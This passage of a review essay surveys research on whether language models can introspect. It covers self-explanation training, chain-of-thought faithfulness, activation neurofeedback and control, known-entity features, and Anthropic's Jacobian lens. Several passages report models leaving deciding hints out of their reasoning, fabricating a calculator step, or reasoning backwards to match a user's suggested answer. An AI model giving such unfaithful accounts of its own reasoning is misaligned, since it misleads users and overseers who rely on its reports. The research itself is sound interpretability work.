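Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of privileged access. But the predecessor explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself, so the advantage apparently comes from similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. The larger Llama's results fit this reading. It scored only 63.9 and 12.6 when it had to learn the map between the two sets of activations from random initial values during the explanation training. Similarity also reduces the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66%. In this task, the model also interprets a vector it is given rather than observing its own computation as it happens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, self-explanation is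 attractive in practice because anyone can obtain it by asking a question in an ordinary chat. The feature task lacks this advantage because the person asking needs access to the activations.

Qwen3-8B was the target for the other two kinds of question. After training, it gave completely correct answers to 64.0% of the patching questions about itself, compared with 54.1% for a Llama model trained on the same answers. On the hint questions, Qwen scored 83.4% and the Llama model scored 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored 5.0% on the patching questions and 8.9% on the hint questions. At that stage, it predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although about half of the answers did change.

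Self-simulation could explain the advantage on hints. A model could compute its answer with and without the hint and compare them, and Llama would get some of Qwen's cases wrong because its own answers differ from Qwen's. *Introspective Coupling*, a follow-up study by Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), supports this explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how it was affected by hints, by whether a moral dispute was described in the first or third person, and by the user's stated role when it decided whether to refuse a request.

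The training explanations described the model as it was before training, but training changed its behaviour slightly. Suppose the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model chooses B both times. A model that had memorised its training explanations would still report that the hint matters. Where the old and new behaviour needed different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral disputes and 63% for refusals. This result depended on a training penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without it, the model's explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

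Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many combinations of layer and token. Patches that shifted the model's answer shifted its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because the answer and the explanation both start from the same question, so damage to an important word affects both. The higher correlation suggests that explanations had come to reuse the computation that produces the answer. A test of accuracy alone could not have shown this, because trained reports can rely on cues that merely correlate with the state they describe, as *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found.

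An explanation by self-simulation identifies a part of the input that affected the answer, but not the steps between that part and the answer. For example, a model could correctly predict that it would not answer "Austin" if the prompt did not mention Dallas, without having any information about the role of Texas.

Self-simulation may also explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no self-advantage with Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. A model can compute the single-token answer to a multiple-choice question in one pass, but they asked about edits to prompts from ordinary conversations, where the reply may run to hundreds of tokens. They describe earlier results with hints as mixed because Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in that setting, while Li and colleagues did.

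### Written reasoning as a self-report

The explanations users see most often are the chains of thought that models write before they answer. Unlike Haiku's explanation of its sum, a chain of thought can be part of the computation it describes, because the model takes it as input while writing the rest. If Haiku had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have used the written 1 in the next step. Its claim to have carried the 1 would then have been true of the written steps, but those steps would still not describe how the network got from "6 + 9" to "15".

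Researchers plant hints in questions to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what decided its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that it can leave out deciding factors. Chen and colleagues (2025) showed the same for reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without an added hint. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had caused the switch, but the written reasoning did not always mention it.

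If a model leaves the hint out of its explanation in this test, the explanation is incomplete. Mentioning the hint doesn't show that the model detected its influence, because the hint is in the prompt and the model can refer to it anyway. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the test also measures what models volunteer, not what they could report if asked. In Li and colleagues' experiment, though, asking the model directly did not help until they had trained it.

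Circuit tracing can also show when a model has invented a step. When Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the circuit contained the step that the model wrote down, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute without a tool, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and Anthropic found no sign of a calculation in the circuit.

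In the third case, the user claimed that they had solved the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, and the circuit shows that it got this by working backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the result. Haiku's written reasoning was therefore faithful for the square root, which it could compute, but it made up the cosine, which it could not.

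*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) attributes much of this unfaithfulness to a mismatch between the network, which works along many paths at once, and text, which presents one step after another. A model's addition of 36 and 59 is an example. The mismatch explains why models leave things out of their explanations better than it explains why a model would claim to have used a calculator when it hadn't. Imitation of human writing seems a likelier cause of that claim.

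The same paper discusses tests in which researchers alter or delete a written step and the final answer often stays the same. It attributes this to redundancy, since a model can reach the same conclusion by several internal routes. A deleted step may therefore have contributed to the original answer even if another route produced that answer without it, so these tests can make written reasoning look less relevant than it was. The paper also cites an attempt to train models to give more faithful explanations by penalising inconsistencies. This only partly worked, and on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not caused their answers.

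Incomplete explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' explanations helped outsiders predict how the models would answer altered questions, and an explanation can do that while giving only some of the true causes. Written steps are most likely to have caused an answer when the problem is too long for the model to solve in a single pass, because the intermediate results then have to go through the text.

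## Experiments on predicting and controlling one's own activations

Experimenters can check a model's claims about a single activation much more easily than its explanation of a whole computation, because they can measure the activation for any sentence and then ask the model to predict or change it. Several groups have done this with a design borrowed from neuroscience. They disagree about whether a model can succeed using only what the text reveals about the activations.

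### Neurofeedback for a language model

In human neurofeedback, a device measures a person's brain activity, a computer turns the measurement into a score, and the person tries to change the score. In experiments on fear, for example, people look at pictures of spiders while trying to lower a fear score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*.

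1. They run the model on a sentence and average the residual stream at one layer over the sentence's tokens, which gives a vector h.
2. They choose a direction w in activation space and compute the value a = w · h.
3. They give the sentence the label 1 if a is above the median for such sentences, and 0 if it is below.
4. They show the model up to 256 sentences with their labels, and tell it only that the label scores "the activation of your brain".

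The sentences come from a collection of short first-person descriptions of right and wrong actions. As an invented example, suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, w is (0.8, −0.6) and the median is 0.

| Sentence | h | a = w · h | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I told my baby I loved her when she cried | (2, 1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 1 |
| I told my baby I hated her when she cried | (−1, 1) | −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4 | 0 |

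If the direction were (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the values would be −0.4 and 1.4, and the two labels would swap. The model can infer which direction the experimenters chose only from the labels.

Now the model has to label a third sentence, "I carried my neighbour's shopping upstairs". It could compare its activations on this sentence with those on the first two. The architecture allows this because the label comes after the sentence, when the sentence's states are already in the key-value cache. (The exception is the last layer, from which Li and colleagues took some labels. A model could only estimate those labels from the layers below.) But the model could also answer "1" because the kind sentence was labelled 1 and the cruel one 0, using only the activations that represent kindness.

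Li and colleagues compared a morality direction, found by training a probe to separate acceptable from unacceptable actions, with principal components, which are directions ordered from most to least by how much activations vary along them from sentence to sentence. Most of the components have no obvious meaning. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the morality labels best, and its accuracy rose quickly with the number of examples before levelling off. It predicted the early components better than the late ones. In every case it did much worse than a classifier with full access to its activations.

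The researchers also told models to imitate one of the labels. In the *explicit* version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the *implicit* version, the experimenters supplied the sentence, so that only the model's processing could differ. Models moved the value in the requested direction in both versions, most strongly for morality, but the implicit effects were much smaller. Prompts aimed at one of the first 32 components moved it more than they moved the average component, while prompts aimed at component 128 or 512 moved it less. Li and colleagues infer that models can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of the thousands in the residual stream.

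In their experiments, prompts aimed at other directions usually worked better for moving an early component than prompts aimed at that component. This fits poorly with the idea that the models were aiming at a direction. It would make sense if they were changing some broad property of the text that affects many directions at once.

### A remembered fact against a contrary claim

The label is harder to guess from the wording if it measures a conflict inside the model. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, created such conflicts with false claims. In one prompt, they wrote that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, a car, and then asked who manufactured it. The model had learned that the answer is Nissan.

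To measure how strongly each name is present while the model reasons about its answer, the researchers take a hidden state from one layer and one position. They insert it in place of "x" in a separate run on the words "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check which name comes up in the continuation. The *dominance* of Fiat is then

number of layer–position pairs whose state brings up Fiat / number of pairs tested

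The researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high, and showed each model 30 questions with their labels, ten from each class. The model then had to label new questions without answering them. Llama 3.3 70B got 46% of the labels right for the remembered fact and 54% for the contrary claim, and Gemma 3 27B got 48% and 42%. Random guessing would get 33%, although a model that favoured the most common class would do somewhat better. On a second task, about which noun a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored between 39% and 43%, and Llama was not significantly above chance.

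In this task, the model does not observe the states it has to label. The experimenters measured dominance in an earlier run, while the model wrote out its reasoning. When the model gives the label, it has not written that reasoning, so those states are not in its cache. It must either anticipate them from the way it is processing the question, which would be a form of self-simulation, or infer them from the question itself.

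To rule out that the models were inferring their answers from the text, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues left the question unchanged and injected a hidden state that encodes the contrary claim. Gemma then labelled the contrary claim's dominance "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and the remembered fact's dominance "high" in 23%, down from 35%. In Llama, the share rose from 7% to 24% for the contrary claim and fell from 36% to 5% for the remembered fact. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that models monitor their own beliefs. They looked for such monitoring because it is part of one proposed indicator of consciousness, but they do not claim that the models are conscious.

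### Predicting the same labels from the input

Singh and colleagues trained probes to test whether the labels could be predicted from the input embeddings alone, before any layer of the model had processed them. For the Infiniti question, a probe would receive only the vectors for "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat", with no information about who made the claim or even that there was one.

| Share of labels predicted correctly | Llama, remembered fact | Llama, contrary claim | Gemma, remembered fact | Gemma, contrary claim |
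|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, from 30 examples | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on the subject and the claimed answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the true and the claimed answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The probes did at least as well as the models in all four cases. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up simple properties such as how common a name is. A model recalls facts about common names more reliably, and a name's frequency also affects how easily a claim in the prompt overrides what the model has learned.

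The comparison shows that someone with no access to the models' processing can predict the labels as well as the models can, so the models' accuracy is not evidence of privileged access. It doesn't show that the models reached their labels in the same way as the probes, because the probes learned from up to 450 questions and the models from 30.

Singh and colleagues ran two similar controls on the experiments with moral sentences. For the first principal component, a probe on the averaged input embeddings matched or beat Llama's predictions when given the same number of examples. For the morality direction, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe that defines w. Each sentence still has a value along the new direction, but that value is unrelated to right and wrong. Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

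This drop could occur even if the model had access to its activations. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a great many directions are compatible with a few hundred labelled sentences, and even a learner that could read every activation might not find the right one. Morality would be easier to learn because the model already represents it. The shuffled labels do show that the original success depended on meaning, which is also available in the text. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the published results do not require privileged access.

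They can also explain the injection experiment. Suppose the model estimates the label from the names in the question. Injecting a state that encodes "Fiat" would then change an input to that estimate and shift the label, just as it would shift the model's answer if it had to name a car company. The injection shows that the state affects the label, but this is weak evidence because most states affect something. A more informative test would measure dominance again under the same injection and check whether the shifted labels had become the correct ones. Even that would not settle whether the model represents the conflict as its own.

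### Holding the sentence constant

The control experiments have the same weakness. A model that sees kind sentences labelled 1 can imitate them by writing another kind sentence, and its activations will then match the label. Aoki and colleagues argue that this could explain even the implicit version, in which the experimenters supply the sentence. The model may prepare to write a kind sentence of its own, and traces of that preparation may remain in its activations while it processes the supplied one.

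Their own design removes the labelled examples. The model must repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it receives a score from 0 to 100, which it has to maximise without knowing what it measures. If p is the probability that a probe assigns to "positive" for the sentence's activations, the score is

- 100p in one condition,
- 100 − 100p in another, and
- a random number in a third.

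A model that can control the state should raise p in the first condition and lower it in the second. Aoki and colleagues tested this with probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth, on two Llama and two Qwen models at five depths. They also asked the models to classify the sentence, for instance as positive or negative, to see whether the classification changed.

In the sentiment tests at the middle layer, p drifted upwards under all three kinds of score. By the last turn, 45 of the 120 comparisons between the first two conditions showed a significant difference in the right direction, but every difference was less than half a standard deviation. Sentiment accounted for 24 of these 45 differences and truth for 8, out of 40 comparisons each. Qwen3-8B produced 19 in 30 comparisons, while the larger Qwen3-32B produced 6.

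Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not reliably control a privileged state, but add that failing their test does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Some of the significant results may not involve control. If a sentiment probe already tends to read a sentence as positive, the first condition produces high scores and the second produces low ones. A run of high scores is good news, and good news earlier in a conversation might shift the probe's reading of a later sentence towards positive. The two conditions would then diverge in the predicted direction without any control by the model. This would also explain why sentiment gave the most positive results, although nobody has tested this explanation.

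*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to separate skill at writing from control of activations. One model writes sentences, and the score comes from the other model's activations on them. Most of the 42 measures are hard to guess from the text, such as activation along random directions or how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. On the study's scale, 100 points cover nearly the whole range that ordinary sentences produce.

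With 20 turns of feedback, Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But both moved the scores of other models by similar amounts, and no model moved its own scores by significantly more than its general writing skill predicts. This is direct evidence for an objection that Aoki and colleagues raised but did not test, that a model can learn from the scores which sentences work even if the activations belong to a different network.

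Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence and told ten models to raise or lower the score over 30 turns. They subtracted the results from random scores to remove the effect of the instruction alone. The remaining difference between raising and lowering was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B, and 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Telling the two Qwen models how the experimenters calculated the score did not change the effect.

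Since the experimenters supplied every word of the sentence, the three models must have processed the same words differently depending on the feedback. This is the best evidence so far that a model can use feedback to change its activations without changing its text, but the effect is less than two per cent of the normal range. The models may also have reacted passively to the scores, because a high score means success under one instruction and failure under the other. This is less likely than in the sentiment tests, because there are many measures and most have nothing to do with good or bad news. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such asymmetries between success and failure, and do not know how the scores influence the activations.

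The scores appear in the conversation, so an outsider can read them too. Success in these experiments therefore shows that a model can change an internal value, but not that it had access to the value before it was given the scores.

### Copying a sentence while thinking about something else

A model can control its activations far better when the prompt names what it should control. Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a comparison condition, Lindsey instructed them *not* to think about the word. For every token of the copied sentence, Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the activations and a concept vector for the word. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

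In Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity at a layer about two-thirds of the way up rose clearly under the "think about" instruction, with peaks on certain tokens. Under "don't think about", it was lower but often still higher than for random other words. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling it to. All the Claude models showed the basic effect, and the gap between the two instructions was typically larger in the older, less capable ones.

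Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, ran the same task on 25 open models with 50 sentences and ten concepts. They measured how far the activations extended along the concept's direction, and compared this with the same measurement when the model copied a sentence without being told to think of anything.

- *Strengthening.* At its best layer, Llama 3.1 8B raised the concept by 14 standard deviations. GPT-OSS 20B managed only 0.8.
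- *Suppressing.* "Do not think about" mostly brought the concept back to its normal level, as if nobody had mentioned it. Gemma 4 31B was the exception and pushed it 1.45 standard deviations below.
- *Grading.* When the instruction was to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, most models produced strengths in roughly the right order.
- *Timing.* Models could concentrate the concept in one part of the sentence, most reliably at the end.
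- *Choosing a layer.* No model could confine the concept to a layer that the instruction specified.

Larger models were not better at controlling their activations. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall score, 0.54 out of 1, and several of the newest models scored near the bottom. In two versions of the open model Olmo, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 by the end, and post-training added only a little. The Olmo models therefore acquired most of this ability before they were trained to follow instructions.

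### Whether control requires a representation of the state

Lindsey remarks that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness. While the model copies the sentence, attention heads can fetch information from the word "aquariums" in the instruction and add it to the residual stream, adding more after "think about" than after "do not think about". No part of the network needs to measure how strongly the concept is present, just as a heater on a timer can control a room's temperature without a thermometer.

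Grading the intensity doesn't change this much, since "3 out of 4" can make the heads fetch more than "2 out of 4" does. Timing requires the model to keep track of its place in the sentence, but it can read that from the text. Choosing a layer is different because the text contains no information about layers, and every model failed at this task. One would expect this pattern if models control their activations through the meaning of the prompt, without representing their own processing. But the failure is not conclusive. Kowalski and colleagues point out that layers cannot write to the layers below them, which may make this task especially hard for a transformer. Later layers would also have to erase a concept that an earlier one had added.

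Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence comes closer to requiring a representation of the state, because the prompt does not name the target and the model has to find which internal change raises the score. In this setup the effects shrink from many standard deviations to a point or two out of a hundred. The model could still succeed by trial and error without measuring the state itself, because the experimenter's probe measures it and the scores are reported in the conversation.

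An experimenter could disturb the activations to test whether the network produces a fixed amount of a concept or monitors the concept's level and adjusts it. While the model copies its sentence and thinks about aquariums at intensity 2, the experimenter would add some of the aquarium vector at a lower layer. If the network produces a fixed amount, the concept should end up stronger by roughly what the experimenter added. If it monitors the level, higher layers or later tokens should contribute less, bringing the concept back to the requested strength. The experiment would also have to include other concept vectors, because a network might dampen any unusually large activation, whatever it represents.

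## Internal representations of what the model knows and is about to say

The evidence so far has come from what models do when an experimenter asks them to predict, explain or control something. A network could also represent facts about itself without being asked and without ever reporting them. Researchers have looked inside networks for signs of whether a model knows an answer and what it is about to say.

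### Knowing whether it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability that they would get a question right. To obtain the targets, they had each model answer every training question many times and counted how often it was correct. The estimates worked well on trivia questions like those in training. On other kinds of task, they were still somewhat informative but less well calibrated.

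Such estimates might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than what the particular model can answer. Nearly every model can name the capital of France, and few can name the birthplace of a minor medieval bishop, so the question alone often predicts whether a model will succeed. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models that they had pretrained on different text. Each model tended to give higher estimates for the questions that only it could answer. General difficulty can't explain this tendency, because it is the same for both models.

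In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a more specific signal, which tracks whether a model knows facts about a given name. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of films, songs, cities and sports players, and counted a name as known if the model got facts about it right. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, they found some features that were active on known names of all four kinds and others that were active on unknown names. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the chat model refuse questions about names it knew, and strengthening a known-name feature made it invent facts about names it didn't know.

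The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas prompt found a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers, it replied that he plays chess. A real name can have the same effect without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one that he had not written.

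These features are closer to self-knowledge than a measure of fame would be, because the names a model recognizes depend on its own training. Other parts of the network also use them, here to determine whether the model answers, and Singh and colleagues would count such use as one kind of evidence that a network represents its own processing. But the Karpathy case suggests that the features track familiarity with a name rather than knowledge of the answer. The network may represent familiarity as one more fact about the person, like a profession.

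Researchers can also probe a model for information about whether its answer is correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state after the last word of a question, before the model wrote anything. A probe trained on trivia predicted whether the answer would be right, including on other factual datasets, and did so better than the model's stated confidence. It did poorly on mathematics. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed models in the middle of a long chain of thought and could predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, so the models apparently had this information but did not use it to stop.

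Two other results from 2025 weaken the case that these probes measure self-knowledge. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang et al.) compared two kinds of false answer. Some come from a real but misleading association with the subject, as when a model gives the city most associated with a person as their birthplace. Others are unconnected to anything the model knows about the subject. The first kind involves the same recall process as correct answers and leaves hidden states that are hard to tell apart from theirs. Only the second kind stood out. The probes may therefore detect whether the model recalled a fact rather than whether that fact is true. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al.) found that a model is generally no better than an unrelated model at judging whether its own answers are correct.

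The features for known names change what a model does, and they depend on its own training. The evidence that probes for correctness detect anything specific to one model is much weaker. A good test would use questions on which two models differ and compare a probe on each model's hidden states with a probe on the other's.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe can find only the property it was trained to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which doesn't require choosing a property in advance. For any activation, it lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

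Suppose that an experimenter adds a small vector δ to the residual stream h(l, i), at layer l and position i. The later layers pass the change on, and it reaches the final layer at position i and at every later position k. If δ is small enough, the change there is proportional to δ:

change in h(L, k) ≈ D · δ

D is the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the derivative of every number in h(L, k) with respect to every number in h(l, i). It differs from one context to the next. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand stretches of ordinary text, and over all pairs of positions with k ≥ i:

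J(l) = average of ∂h(L, k) / ∂h(l, i)

To read an activation, they multiply it by J(l) and then treat the result as if it were the final state, where W is the matrix that turns final states into scores for tokens:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h(l, i)))

Each token w also has its own direction, the J-lens vector v(w) = J(l)ᵀ · u(w), where u(w) is the row of W for w. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that averaging commutes with the rest of the calculation, so v(w) is the direction in which a small step raises w's average score fastest.

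Averaging over contexts separates what an activation means in general from what it does in one context. In an invented example, a step in a certain direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every context. It also raises the score of "eight" by 3, but only in the one context in a hundred that contains a question about legs. The averages are 2 and 0.03, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

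An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(l) and applies W directly to the intermediate state. This works in late layers but less well in earlier ones, which encode words differently. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) applied both methods to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

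Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations that can be made by combining a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. They restrict the combinations because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted sums of J-lens vectors could produce any activation. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest allowed combination. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they used most, this part never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in activations. It had recognisable content only from about 38% to 92% of the way up the network. In the last few layers, the readout became the next token.

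### Four tests of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". When they swapped the activation's strengths along the Soccer and Rugby vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model said "Rugby".

This result is not surprising, because the method selects directions that make the model say the word. The rest of the representation matters surprisingly little. The researchers split the full representation of a concept, measured without the lens, into a J-space part, with only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They swapped each part separately, at equal strength. They did the same with unspoken intermediate steps in factual questions.

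| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's five likeliest reports | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row indicates that even the small effect of the remainder mostly passed through the J-space on its way to the output.

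In Lindsey's terms, the model's report of the sport is grounded, and it does not depend on the model's earlier text. But it does not require a metacognitive representation, since having picked "soccer" as the next word would be enough. Experiments in which a model must first say whether it notices an inserted concept require more than that.

*Directed control.* The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven". Without an instruction, such words almost never appeared. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction. Lindsey had found the same pattern with concept vectors.

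The lens also shows words for the activity itself, such as "thinking" and "imagery". These look like representations of a mental act, but they may just echo the prompt, which had described one. Another version of the test avoids this problem. The model read the same passage after being asked either what the next word would be or what part of speech it would be. "Adjective" appeared in the readout only after the second question, although the model correctly supplied an adjective after the first. The network evidently used the property in both cases, but put its name into the J-space only when the answer required it.

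*Silent reasoning.* The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" resembles the Dallas prompt, with "spider" as the unspoken step. Replacing the model's internal vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect at clearly earlier layers than swapping the answers, which would not happen if the "spider" vector worked only by containing a bit of "8".

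The model can also use one representation to answer several kinds of question. The same swap of France for China changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 relations like these, though, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked well for countries and badly for number words.

The most informative test compares tasks that need the same fact. The model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when that was its only task.

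A second comparison used line length. To break lines in the right place, a model must track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and shifting the numbers from the forties to the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, the model answered "46", and the same shift changed the answer to "65".

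The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when they removed the vectors across most of the middle layers. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

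This division helps explain some failures of self-report. A network can use information about its own text or processing that is not in a form it can report. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Haiku's inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59 may be an example, although nobody has established whether the steps of that sum were outside its J-space. Even inside the J-space, the lens lists active concepts but not the relations between them. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, researchers cannot tell from the list which led to which.

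### Whether the result is built into the method

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that the J-lens measures little more than the model's tendency to report information. Information the model can report would naturally be useful for reasoning too, and directions chosen for their effect on the output would influence many later components. Hoel also points out that the simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure, and that Gurnee and colleagues call their boundary between the workspace and the final layers "somewhat post-hoc".

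This explains the test of report well, and it partly explains the finding that many components read J-space vectors. It explains selectivity less well. If the J-lens picked out whatever most influences the output, swapping Spanish for French should also have disturbed the continuation, since every word of it depends on the language. It is also not obvious why a concept's reportable part should carry its effect on silent reasoning when over four fifths of the representation lies elsewhere.

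Anthropic published three invited replies to the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes that he is convinced models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and he regards the J-space as a useful approximation of it. The lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, and averaging over text adds noise.

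Nanda's team repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on reports, directed control worked moderately well, and the multilingual tests succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of errors in the set-up or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the best evidence that J-lens vectors carry silent reasoning comes from Anthropic's own models.

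The layer structure also varies between models. In Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the J-lens vectors divides the layers into three distinct blocks. Nanda's team found blurrier and more numerous bands in Qwen, and an early outside analysis of open models, reproduced in The Intrinsic Perspective, shows no sharp division into three. These differences are evidence against the idea that all language models have a single, well-bounded workspace. They are less relevant to whether particular concepts are available for report and reasoning, which the experimenters tested by swapping one concept for another.

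### Traces of self-monitoring

The lens mostly shows words related to the subject matter, such as spiders or Spanish. In a few experiments, Gurnee and colleagues found words that seem to be assessments of the model's own behaviour.

The researchers first asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices. Then they wrote the start of its answer for it, choosing the option it liked less. Right after the choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. It was much weaker when they had written in the preferred option, a factual error, or a choice that did not suit the third person making it, such as a campaigner against high living costs voting to raise food prices.

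The model rarely acted on this signal. In 88% of cases it argued for the option forced on it, and in 11% it ended its turn. After factual errors and unsuitable choices for third parties, it defended the mistake 3% of the time.

The control with the preferred option uses the same dilemmas, so it shows that "BUT" is not just a reaction to a topic with two sides. Still, a J-lens vector is by definition a disposition to say a word. The network may represent the choice as contrary to its preferences, or it may only retain a tendency to argue for the other option, with the text it was given overriding that tendency. One could remove the "BUT" vector and then ask the model whether it agreed with the answer. If its reply changed, that would at least show that the model can use the signal to report on itself.

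In another experiment, the researchers told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about a certain concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept nearly always appeared in the readout anyway. So did words of failure:

| Words in the readout while copying | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail", told not to think of the concept | 17% of trials | 93% of trials |
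| "damn", told not to think of the concept | 30% of trials | 82% of trials |
| Either of these, told to think of the concept | never | never |

The copied text was identical in all conditions, so the model could not have noticed its failure by rereading the text. But it may not have noticed the failure at all. People usually fail when they try not to think of something, so the instruction alone could call up words about failing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the failure causes these words. An experimenter could test this by removing the forbidden concept from the activations and checking whether "damn" also disappears.

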